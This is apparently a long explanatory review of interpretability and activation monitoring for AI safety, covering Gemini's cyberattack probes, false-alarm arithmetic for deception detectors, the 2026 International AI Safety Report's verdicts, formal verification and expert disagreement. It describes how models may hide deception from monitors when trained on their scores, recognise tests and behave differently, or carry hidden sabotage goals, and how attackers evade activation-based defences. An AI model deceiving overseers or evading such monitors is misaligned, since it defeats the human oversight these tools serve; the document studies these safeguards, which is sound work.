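Marks objected to the conclusion about autoencoders. He argued that even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into meaningful concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe, so the experiment didn't test how good the autoencoder was. One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that failing at it where a simple probe succeeds is still evidence against the method.

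Marks also argued that a linear probe used only as a classifier should not count as interpretability. Better probes make internal monitoring more useful, so the reports can show progress in monitoring without showing that researchers understand models any better.

### A probe in a working product

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes what it took to move probes from experiments to Gemini, Google's commercial model. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to separate from legitimate work because a security engineer protecting a network asks many of the same questions as an attacker.

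Probes trained on short prompts did unexpectedly badly on long ones, partly because of averaging over tokens. Suppose 10 tokens of a request score 5 each and all the others score −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is (50 − 10) / 20 = 2. If the same request is inside a document of 1,000 tokens, the average is (50 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.94, and the probe misses it.

Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves this, but a single stray token can then cause a false alarm, and a long document has more chances to contain one. One of the new designs averages over short windows, of ten tokens by default, and takes the highest of these averages. In the example, a window containing the whole request still averages 5, while a stray token scoring 5 among nine that score −1 averages only −0.4. (The actual design also gives more weight to some tokens than to others.)

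Training the probes directly on long prompts gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much. Even with the new designs, the probes needed varied training data to generalise broadly. Kramár and colleagues write that they have not fully solved the problem for conversations with several turns or for disguised requests.

Their best probes performed about as well as using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In a cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the larger model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the error bars are wide. Google has since used such probes in the public version of Gemini. This is strong evidence that monitoring activations is practical, but the probes detect misuse by users, and success at that does not show that they would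 detect deception by the model itself.

### Many false alarms, and why they may be acceptable

Deception might also be far rarer in use than in any test set. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Out of a million responses, 100 are deceptive and the probe catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. The share of correct alarms is

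95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The same probe would look excellent in a laboratory test in which half the responses were deceptive.

| Share of responses that are deceptive | Correct alarms per million responses | False alarms per million responses | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A company could not punish users, shut down a system or report an incident based on an alarm that is wrong 99 times out of 100. For half of the alarms in the last row to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take more than 30,000 honest responses without a false alarm, according to the formula for clean test runs.

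The probe is still useful for triage, or deciding which responses to examine more closely. Its 10,094 alarms make up about 1% of the responses and contain 95% of the deceptive ones. The same number of responses chosen at random would contain about one deceptive response on average. A larger model could then check the alarms, as in Google's cascade. If it caught 90% of the deceptive responses among them and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones, people would have about 86 correct alarms and 100 false ones to review. This calculation assumes that the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. A larger model that reads only the text may well miss deception that leaves no trace there.

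The absence of an alarm is also some evidence that a response is not deceptive. Of the 989,906 responses that raise no alarm, 5 are deceptive, or about 1 in 200,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the check. In a safety case, this would support the premise that safeguards stop most attempts at sabotage. But this evidence depends entirely on the 95% detection rate, which the developer measured on known examples, and nobody knows the true share of deceptive responses in use.

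### Efficient, but lacking robustness and reliability

In the February 2026 edition's table of safeguards, Bengio and colleagues write that "model internal computation monitors" can be an efficient way to detect deception, but that current methods lack robustness and reliability. They are more favourable about content filters, which screen inputs and outputs, and describe them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks.

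The word "efficient" is easy to justify, because reading activations takes almost no extra computation and a probe may detect things that the text doesn't show. The tests with role-play, new styles and long prompts explain the doubts about reliability, although most of them came out after the edition's cut-off in December 2025. In each test, a probe that worked well on one kind of data did worse on another. A company would notice such a drop only if it had labelled examples of the new kind of data.

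A robust monitor must also withstand people who try to make it fail. Bengio and colleagues cite a paper that found attackers can get past defences that read activations, and Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

Companies monitor their systems despite these weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a review published in August 2026, describes monitoring and intervention tools as nearly universal among the most advanced systems, though developers apply them with varying rigour. It also says many people consider these tools an essential part of a safety case. These claims cover all kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of internal activations.

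*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* and Bengio and colleagues both warn that monitors can become less reliable if developers use their scores in training. If training rewards a model for a low deception score, the model can lower its score either by deceiving less or by representing deception in a way the monitor no longer detects. A developer who cites a monitor in a safety case would therefore also have to show that they did not use its scores to train the model.

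## The February 2026 report: its verdict on interpretability and verification

The February 2026 edition assesses activation monitors and interpretability separately. Bengio and colleagues' table of safeguards groups "interpretability and safety verification tools" with methods for developing safer models, such as data curation, and groups activation monitors with methods for controlling a model in use. According to the table, interpretability and verification tools let evaluators give higher-confidence assurances of safety, but current methods rely on assumptions and are "rarely competitive performance-wise in practice".

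### The verdict and its wording

In the report's section on technical challenges, Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. They add that interpretability techniques require "major simplifying assumptions" and "can be misleading if used incorrectly". Without reliable explanations, they say, it is harder to design oversight and testing standards, and to decide who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

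In its section on safeguards, the International AI Safety Report 2026 states that methods for interpreting internals are "currently not common or known to be competitive with other evaluation techniques". Neither these methods nor formal verification have seen much use in production systems. By contrast, developers use adversarial training on almost every leading model, which means they attack the model and train it to resist the attacks.

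"Not known to be competitive" is a weaker claim than "rarely competitive". It would be true even if nobody had compared the methods, whereas "rarely competitive" implies that researchers did compare them and interpretability usually did worse. Researchers have compared them on some tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, where Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes. For finding hidden goals, the edition cites an audit of a single model with a planted goal, which is too little for a comparison.

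Bengio and colleagues also write that current evaluation methods, the standard against which interpretability is compared, produce "unreliable assessments" of what models can do and how they tend to behave. Interpretability could therefore become competitive with these methods and still be far from verifying that a model is safe.

### How well the references support each claim

Bengio and colleagues cite 15 works on why model outputs are hard to explain and how explanations can fail, but none from 2025, although their section on safeguards does cite work from that year. They therefore omit a year of research on explanations that came out before the edition's cut-off, including Anthropic's circuit tracing and the work on autoencoders for untrained models. The omission probably doesn't change the verdict, since that year's research brought new doubts as well as progress.

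Three of the 15 works support the claim that networks spread information over many neurons: Geoffrey Hinton's *Distributed Representations* (1984), a 2013 review that Bengio co-wrote, and Duede's *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023). All three concern neural networks in general. The BERT neuron that seemed to mean different things in different datasets is more direct evidence about language models.

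The edition cites five works from 2023 and 2024 for its claim about simplifying assumptions, all on sparse autoencoders. They support the claim well for that method, which assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations and that only a few concepts are present at once. But the claim is about interpretability techniques in general, and probes and attribution graphs rely on partly different assumptions.

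Most of these five works come from AI companies. The reference list marks such works with an asterisk but omits it from Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, so counting asterisks slightly underestimates how much of the evidence comes from companies.

The claim that techniques can mislead has the strongest support. The report cites seven works for it. Five are the studies of saliency maps, BERT neurons, subspace patching, circuit scores and feature absorption, and the other two are *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) and *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020).

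This evidence supports a stronger criticism than the edition's phrase "if used incorrectly", which suggests that a careful user would be safe. Some of the failures do depend on the user, such as choosing an easy test for a circuit. But some saliency methods, though used correctly, produced maps that hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized, and feature absorption comes from the autoencoder's own training objective. In both cases, a competent researcher could follow the standard procedure and still get a misleading result.

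*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a review of unsolved problems, is the source for the statement that computer scientists cannot give robust, quantifiable assurances. A specialist review is a reasonable source because no experiment could show that such an assurance doesn't exist, though a single counterexample would refute the claim.

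The report cites only one work for "rarely competitive", *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). *AxBench* found that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering. This is direct evidence about one method on one task, but the table row also covers audits and mathematical proofs. Other work also supports the claim, including the Google DeepMind comparison and the MIB benchmark.

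The favourable half of the verdict has the weakest support. The table's only source for the claim that these tools enable higher-confidence assurances is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a way to build AI systems with safety guarantees. Bengio is a co-author. A proposal does not show that any evaluator has given such an assurance, least of all by interpreting a model, so "could enable" would have been more accurate than "enable".

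The edition also cites this proposal, and the review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, for the claim about production use. Neither paper surveys what companies do, and both came out before Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5. The claim is still plausible, because one company's audit is consistent with "little use".

Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers want to inspect a model's internals to identify risks or argue more convincingly that the model is safe. They again cite Sharkey and colleagues' review, along with *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, which argues that auditors need to do more than send inputs and read outputs. Auditors need access to inspect a model's internals, but access doesn't guarantee that the inspection will work. The evidence that it can work is the audit of the model with a planted objective,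 which the edition fairly calls a proof of concept.

### Why "promising but immature" is a poor summary

In the February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that there is "significant debate among experts over the promise" of interpretability and formal verification. It is fair to summarise the report as judging both methods immature, but it does not endorse the view that they are promising.

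The February 2026 International AI Safety Report uses the words "promise" and "immature" more directly about topics other than interpretability. It says that filtering harmful material out of training data "shows promise" for making models more reliably safe, and it calls research on how to measure AI capabilities and real-world impacts "immature and fragmented."

The difference matters to a government deciding whether to plan around these methods. "Promising but immature" implies that they will probably work with enough time and money. The edition's wording leaves open whether they will ever be good enough, so a government that relied on them would be taking one side in an unresolved debate.

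### Three editions compared

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits stated | Explanations "severely limited"; mechanistic interpretability cannot rule out harmful actions | Explanations "remain severely limited"; "unclear" whether interpreting internals could offer guarantees | Explanations "remain unreliable"; no robust, quantifiable assurances |
| Advances credited | Occasional help with diagnostics and with finding vulnerabilities | "Some progress", including automatic discovery of features in large models | A proof-of-concept audit; Anthropic's study of situational awareness and "intent" |
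| Use in practice | Mechanistic interpretability not yet "useful and competitive" | Tools for editing models not yet useful and reliable | "Not common"; "little use" in production systems |
| Disagreement recorded | Potential to help with rigorous assessments "is debated" | Usefulness for training and testing listed as an evidence gap | "Significant debate" over the methods' promise |

The report's account of interpretability's limits changed the least between editions, while its account of advances changed more. The January 2025 edition mostly credited researchers with finding features in larger models, whereas both examples in the 2026 edition are investigations of a particular model's behaviour. Such an investigation is much closer to verification than a list of features, although neither example produced an error rate.

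Bengio and colleagues describe the disagreement more explicitly in 2026 than in 2024, but they do not identify the sides. They also say the disagreement covers formal verification.

Interpretability has also become less prominent. The May 2024 edition listed the difficulty of explaining outputs in the highlights of its executive summary. The 2026 executive summary mentions only in passing that models' inner workings "remain poorly understood". Its list of key developments since the previous edition omits interpretability but includes the growing difficulty of testing models that can recognise a test. That difficulty is a main reason for looking inside models, so the need for interpretability has grown even though the verdict on it has barely improved.

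### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification does not require explaining how a network works. It can prove a property for a whole range of inputs by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a network's input *x* can be anything from 0 to 1. Two neurons each pass on *x*, and the output is the first neuron minus the second, so the output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only each neuron's range, 0 to 1, can prove only that the output lies between −1 and 1. It therefore can't prove the safety property "the output never exceeds 0.5", even though the property is true. In a deep network, such overestimates can grow from layer to layer until the proven range is too wide to be useful.

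A verifier can avoid the error by considering two cases for each neuron, one where its sum is positive and one where its sum is negative and it passes on zero. Within each combination of cases, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a network with 100 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Practical tools can eliminate many of them at once, but a leading general-purpose model has vastly more than 100 neurons.

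Bengio and colleagues cite three works to support the claim that researchers are trying to construct proofs about models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argue for a programme of research. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) derives statistical guarantees about a model's outputs that hold with high probability, which is a weaker assurance than a proof for every input. None of the three contains a proof that a leading model is safe.

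### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a way around the size of the network. In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, a system needs a quantitative safety guarantee, which comes from three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states the property that the system should have
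- a verifier, which establishes that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model

Suppose an AI system controls a drug pump. The specification is that the concentration *c* of the drug in the patient's blood must never exceed 10 milligrams per litre. According to the world model, the body removes 20% of the drug every hour, and a dose of *d* units adds between 0.4*d* and 0.6*d*:

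next *c* = 0.8*c* + *kd*, where *k* is between 0.4 and 0.6

The verifier checks each dose in advance against the worst case, *k* = 0.6. If *c* is 8, it requires 6.4 + 0.6*d* to be no more than 10, so the largest safe dose is 6 units. If the AI system proposes 5 units, the verifier allows it, because the concentration can reach at most 9.4. It blocks 7 units, which could bring the concentration to 10.6. A dose of zero is always safe, since the concentration then falls. So if the world model is right and the concentration starts at or below 10, it never exceeds 10.

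The proof doesn't depend on how the AI system chose the dose, so the guarantee would be just as strong if the system were a neural network that nobody understands. This is the approach's main attraction compared with interpretability.

The guarantee also doesn't have to be absolute, because Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a probability distribution over several world models. If the verifier proved that the limit holds in world models with a combined probability of 99.9%, the developer could state that the risk of exceeding it is at most 0.1%. But somebody has to justify those probabilities, and there may be little data for a new technology.

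### Three objections, and what proponents can answer

Bengio and colleagues raise three objections to proofs of safety: the proofs assume that the testing context matches deployment, they are untested against many types of adversaries, and they cannot currently be scaled to large models. Dalrymple and colleagues published their framework almost two years earlier, but parts of it are relevant to these objections.

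The pump shows why a mismatch between testing and deployment matters. Suppose a patient's kidneys work poorly, so the body removes only 10% of the drug per hour. A dose of 5 units could then raise the concentration from 8 to 0.9 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 10.2. The verifier's calculation contains no mistake, but the patient gets too much of the drug because the world model is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. The pump's designers could allow for patients whose bodies remove as little as 5% of the drug per hour. The verifier would then require 0.95 × 8 + 0.6*d* to be no more than 10, so the largest dose would be 4 units. This protects the patient with weak kidneys but also limits the dose for everyone else, and it still assumes that nobody removes less than 5%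 per hour.

Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model doesn't have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. The pump's model can leave out the weather, for instance. This makes the approach practical for some narrow systems, but someone still has to judge correctly what the model can leave out.

A system could also learn its world model and keep checking it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes this for agents that learn by trial and error. As an agent gains experience, it would improve its predictions and build a simplified, symbolic version of its world model that a verifier can analyse. The paper cites earlier research in which agents learned world models with measurable error. If the pump's predictions were known to be wrong by at most 0.5 milligrams per litre, the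 verifier could enforce a limit of 9.5 instead of 10. This only partly answers the objection about deployment, because an error measured on past patients may not hold for the next one. The paper presents a vision for future research, not a working general-purpose system.

Adversaries are harder to deal with because they look for whatever the world model left out. If someone tampers with the pump's sensor so that it reads 4 when the true concentration is 8, the verifier calculates that 11 units would bring the concentration to at most 3.2 + 6.6 = 9.8 and allows the dose, but the true concentration could reach 13. The world model is required to cover all relevant effects, including sensor tampering and any other attack that could lead to an overdose, but its designers can include only the attacks they think of. Another part of the objection is that the proofs are untested, which only testing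 can address.

The objection about scale is strongest against proofs about a network's weights. The pump's verifier avoids it by checking one proposed dose against one equation, so the size of the AI system doesn't matter. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that advanced AI could also help produce proofs. A simple program can check a finished proof even if no one trusts the AI that found it.

But for general-purpose AI, this moves much of the difficulty from the network to the world model and the specification. No equation describes "never help anyone make a weapon". The world model would have to predict what people will do with a paragraph about chemistry, and the specification would have to define "help". Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national strategies for responding to biological threats. The answer could help with education and defence, but it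 could also help an attacker.

A specification such as "never delete files outside this folder" is much easier to formalise. Proofs might therefore support a safety case's premise that safeguards would stop certain harmful actions well before they could support a claim about everything a chatbot might write.

### What a safety case built on interpretability would need

A safety case based on interpretability can't set aside how the model makes its decisions, because that is its evidence. Suppose a developer argues that a model has no hidden goal of sabotaging its users' software, because auditors searched its internals and found none. The argument needs at least four premises:

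- Faithfulness: the auditors' explanations describe what the model actually computes.
- Coverage: the search could have found the goal wherever it was in the model and whatever inputs activate it.
- A measured error rate: the developer knows how often the method misses such goals, and how often it raises a false alarm.
- Stability: the findings still hold after any further training.

Small weaknesses in several of these add up. Suppose a model does have a hidden goal, and there is a 60% chance that the auditors' autoencoder has a usable feature for it. If it has one, there is an 80% chance that the feature activates on the test inputs. If it activates, there is a 70% chance that the auditors recognise what it means. The overall chance of finding the goal is then

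0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

If the auditors thought at the start that there was a 10% chance of a hidden goal, and their method never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers this only to about 7%. Now suppose the developer trains the model further, and this has a 5% chance of introducing a hidden goal where there was none. The probability rises to about 12%, which is higher than before the audit. (All these figures are invented.)

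The evidence that the 2026 edition cites is strongest on faithfulness, but it mostly shows how explanations can be unfaithful. The studies of patching and circuit scores show that an explanation can pass a reasonable test without describing what the model normally does. Anthropic's circuit tracing better supports explanations of some individual outputs, but a claim that a model has no hidden goal also depends on what the model does on the many prompts that the method could not explain.

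The coverage requirement is clearly unmet, because autoencoders miss some concepts and their features sometimes fail to activate. Auditors also see activations only for the inputs they try.

The cited evidence includes no error rate for detecting hidden goals. To show with 95% confidence that a method finds at least 95% of them, researchers would need to test it on 59 independent models with different planted goals and find every one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The edition cites one such model, and by the same standard a single success is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 5%. Even 59 successes would leave some doubt about goals that arise by accident, because these may differ from planted ones.

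Anthropic's suppression of evaluation awareness had a stronger effect on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on the finished model, which is direct evidence against assuming that results stay stable across versions. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which simple modifications to a model got around its safeguards. A developer would have to repeat the audit after each substantial update, and could not assume that an autoencoder or probe from the old version still worked on the new one.

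An audit that finds a problem needs much less evidence than one that concludes a model is safe. The auditors have to show that the problem is real, for example by intervening in the model and checking that its behaviour changes as they predict. They don't need to have searched everywhere or to know how many other problems they missed, and they can report what they found before anyone trains the model further. Current interpretability methods are therefore better suited to challenging a developer's safety case than to supporting one.

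## How contributors and reviewers disagreed about near-term usefulness

The International AI Safety Report records a debate among experts over interpretability without identifying who took which side. The 2026 edition lists its writers and reviewers but doesn't attribute comments to them, and a disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent any individual's views. Several of these people had already published on the question, as had researchers at companies that reviewed the edition. Their publications help to reconstruct the debate, but they don't show what anyone told the writers during drafting.

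| Person | Role in the 2026 edition | Published position |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | None listed; his company, Anthropic, was an industry reviewer | Interpretability could become a reliable way to diagnose models |
| Stephen Casper | Writing group | Rigorous audits need access to a model's internals |
| Dan Hendrycks | Informal reviewer | The search for mechanistic explanations will probably fail |
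| Arvind Narayanan | Senior adviser | Safety depends on context more than on the model |
| Sayash Kapoor | Writing group | The same, in an essay with Narayanan |
| Neel Nanda | None listed; his employer, Google DeepMind, was an industry reviewer | Useful as one safeguard among several, but not a reliable way to find deception |
| John McDermid | Senior adviser | Explanations should be part of a wider account of how people developed the system |

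### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

The best-known hopeful case is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wants a checkup for AI models, something like a brain scan, that is highly likely to find many kinds of problems. These include tendencies to deceive or seek power, and weaknesses that let "jailbreak" prompts bypass safety training.

Amodei says Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He forecasts that a sophisticated and reliable "MRI for AI", which would work even on very advanced models, will take 5 to 10 years, arriving between 2030 and 2035. He also thinks AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts are right, the MRI will arrive years after the systems it is most needed for. He calls this a race, and supports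 export controls on chips partly because a lead over China could give interpretability more time.

He is optimistic because of recent results, including the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, circuit tracing and the audit of the model with a planted objective. He admits that a gap remains between this theory and practical value. He also believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the features found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most about 3% of them.

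Amodei's best argument is that interpretability can serve as an independent check. Training can teach a model to look well behaved, so he wants a hidden test that plays no part in training. Developers should therefore avoid training directly on interpretability results or using them too often to decide what to change.

For example, suppose 10 out of 100 models have a hidden goal, and a scan finds 6 of those 10 without any false alarms. If the developer scraps the 6, 94 models remain and 4 of them, or about 4%, have a hidden goal. Suppose the developer instead keeps training the 6 until their scans are clean, and this removes the goal from 3 of them but only hides it from the scan in the other 3. All 100 models now pass, but 7 of them have a hidden goal. A clean scan is then weaker evidence that a model has no hidden goal than it was when the developer scrapped the 6, even though the scanner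 is the same.

Amodei does not ask governments to require such scans. He thinks the practice is too undeveloped for a law to specify what companies should do, and prefers a rule requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. So his view of what governments can rely on today is close to the report's. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, and writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage over its competitors.

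### What auditors could do with access

Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued for a more immediate step. Casper and colleagues' paper on the limits of black-box audits compares what auditors can do with different levels of access. Black-box access lets them send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as documentation and training data. Three of the co-authors also worked on the 2026 edition, Ben Bucknall as a chapter lead and Alan Chan and Marius Hobbhahn as informal reviewers.

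Much of the case for giving auditors access to a model's weights would hold even if interpretability did not work. Suppose an auditor is looking for a 20-token prompt that makes a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens misbehave. Trying every possible change to a single token would take about a million queries (20 × 50,000). An auditor with the weights can instead compute gradients once to roughly estimate the effect of all these changes, then test only the most promising ones. Auditors with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which can bring out harmful abilities that it does not show in ordinary tests. They can use gradients and fine-tuning without explaining any of the model's computations.

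Casper and colleagues also say that interpretability tools allow stronger assurances about what a system knows and can do. The evidence for this is weaker, because Claude could name London boroughs for which Anthropic's largest autoencoder had no feature. Researchers can support access without having much confidence in current methods. Casper also helped write Sharkey and colleagues' review of open problems, which describes many failures like the missing borough features.

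*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can use the same tests on any model, regardless of its internals, and black-box access carries fewer risks than handing over the weights. The paper goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, since a model may recognise the test and behave differently. It does not settle when auditors need more access.

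Casper and colleagues suggest reducing the security risk through "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any analysis they like without being able to copy the weights. This would also let outsiders check a developer's claims about a model's internals.

### Hendrycks's case against mechanistic explanations

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott answered Amodei in May 2025 with an essay in AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that AI models are complex systems, which scientists usually study from the top down. Meteorologists, for example, do not forecast the weather by following every molecule in the atmosphere.

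Hendrycks and Hiscott's most interesting argument compares the size of a model with the size of an explanation. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. If such a short explanation captured everything the model does, developers could probably replace the model with a much smaller one. So the explanation has to leave things out, and it will tend to leave out unusual cases, where safety problems often arise. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, later a senior adviser to the 2026 edition, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture, the problem would have been solved long ago.

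This is a good argument against explaining a whole model, and therefore against using such an explanation to show that the model has no hidden goals. It is weaker against narrower uses. An auditor who wants to know whether a model recognised a test needs to understand only one aspect of the model, and a short account of that aspect might be accurate enough.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Besides the problems with saliency maps, BERT neurons and sparse autoencoders, they discuss feature visualisation, a 2015 method meant to show which features activate a neuron in an image classifier. The pictures were often too abstract to interpret, and many neurons responded to several unrelated things. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the company's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task. They found a group of components that seemed responsible,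 but these did less well when the task's format changed slightly.

From this record, the AI Frontiers essay concludes that the returns on interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". This is too harsh. Anthropic had published the audit of a planted objective and its circuit-tracing work two months earlier, and the essay mentions neither. The newsletter version also says that Google DeepMind had given mechanistic interpretability as a whole a lower priority, when the team had done so only for sparse autoencoders. (The website version gets this right.)

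Hendrycks still supports looking inside models. He and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, a form of representation-level interpretability that Hendrycks helped develop, so he too is arguing for his own line of work. The essay argues that Amodei's MRI analogy supports this approach, because an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

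The report uses "interpretability" for both approaches, so some of the "debate over interpretability" may be between people who all want to examine a model's internals but prefer different methods. Representation-level methods have also failed in some cases. For example, some deception probes raise false alarms when a user asks for role-play.

### When the danger is outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University raise a different objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024). They argue that most questions about AI safety have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model.

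One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is an email that tells its recipient about an urgent deadline and asks them to click a link. A marketing department might want such an email, and so might a criminal who controls the linked website. The model has no access to the website, so to refuse all requests for phishing emails, it would have to refuse to write emails. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email.

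Their essay does not discuss interpretability, but it implies a limit on what interpretability could achieve here. If the marketer and the criminal send exactly the same words, with no other information, the model computes the same activations for both, so no feature or probe could distinguish them. A developer might do better by looking at each account's history.

This conflicts with part of Amodei's case. He hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that jailbreaks may be fixable, but the criminal in their example doesn't need a jailbreak.

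They say that the argument applies less strongly to accidents, and that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its use. A hidden goal is a property of the model, but the harm it causes can also depend on the system. For example, a coding assistant with a hidden goal of sabotaging software can do more damage if it can change files without review. Internal evidence about a model's goals would therefore cover only part of a safety case, mostly for harms that start with the model and not with its user.

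### Nanda's reduced ambitions

Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team whose probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. He once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Soon after Amodei's essay, he published an online post in a personal capacity explaining why he had changed his mind.

Nanda's post is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He doubts that current research will produce a highly reliable way to check such a system, whether by interpretability or by behavioural tests, and suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He thinks supporters of interpretability judge their own methods by a lower standard than behavioural tests, which they correctly criticise because a deceptive model can fake its behaviour. Researchers can't look up what a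 feature really means, and it is very hard to show that a model contains no mechanism for deception.

Nanda also describes a "long tail" inside models, a mass of special-case rules and half-learned patterns alongside the orderly structure that researchers find. He guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the orderly part, but he isn't sure. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that interpretability tools cannot decode. He is cautious about the whole prediction because it depends on future research, which AI systems could change by doing research themselves.

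One reply to the post suggested a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. Another participant answered that existing explanations covered roughly 20–50% of the small parts of models they tried to explain. Even 99.9% might not be enough, because harmless-looking parts can combine in unexpected ways.

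Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025 for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead". Nanda once saw a low chance that the field would be enormously important, and now sees a high chance that it will be moderately important. In the interview, he calls himself a "big convert to probes", which he describes as simple and boring but effective. He also thinks that developers who get the early stages right can be "pretty confident" that a system isn't sabotaging them, so he is much more hopeful about the next few generations of models than about superintelligence.

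In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published on 1 December, Nanda (2025) says that his team gave up trying to understand models completely as a result. It now checks its methods on tasks that researchers can measure today and that stand in for a safety goal. He cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. This is the clearest change of view among the people discussed here, and it came just too late for the 2026 edition.

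Deception detectors are harder to test in this way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can be confident are strategic deception. A false statement in an experiment may come from confusion or role-play. If researchers label such cases as deception, a detector can score very well without being able to recognise strategic deception. The problem applies equally to detectors that read text, so it does not favour either side of the disagreement.

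### Much of the evidence is common ground

These people disagree less about experimental results than readers might think from their essays. Nanda and Casper, for example, both co-authored Sharkey and colleagues' list of open problems. Nanda and Hendrycks both draw on Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, and Amodei concedes that practical value lags behind theory.

They differ more about how much weight to give each result. Amodei treats the audit of the planted objective as a sign that the methods are starting to work. Someone who shares Hendrycks's view could answer that earlier methods also looked promising at first. The audit can't show who is right, because the teams that looked inside the model could also search its training data.

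*Pando*, a benchmark published in April 2026, compares methods fairly by testing them on the same model with the same information. An agent receives 10 examples of a model's inputs and outputs, sometimes with the results of interpretability tools, and has to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. Depending on the version, the model explains its decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all.

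When the explanations were truthful, prompting the model did at least as well as every method that used its internals. When the explanations were missing or misleading, some internal methods helped, particularly those based on gradients, but most failed even with full access to the model.

These results partly support both sides. Safety researchers worry most about models that hide their reasons, and that is where the internal methods helped. But the results also suggest that access to a model's internals is not enough, since a tool has to pick out the information that determines the decision. In *Pando*, researchers can check each prediction against the model's real decisions, which they cannot do when they look for an unknown goal.

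### Dates and deadlines

The sharpest disagreement is about what interpretability will achieve. Amodei would bet strongly on a reliable diagnostic tool within 5 to 10 years. Nanda does not expect interpretability to be highly reliable for superintelligence without a breakthrough. The AI Frontiers essay recommends reducing investment in mechanistic interpretability, without ending the research altogether, and planning on the assumption that it won't work.

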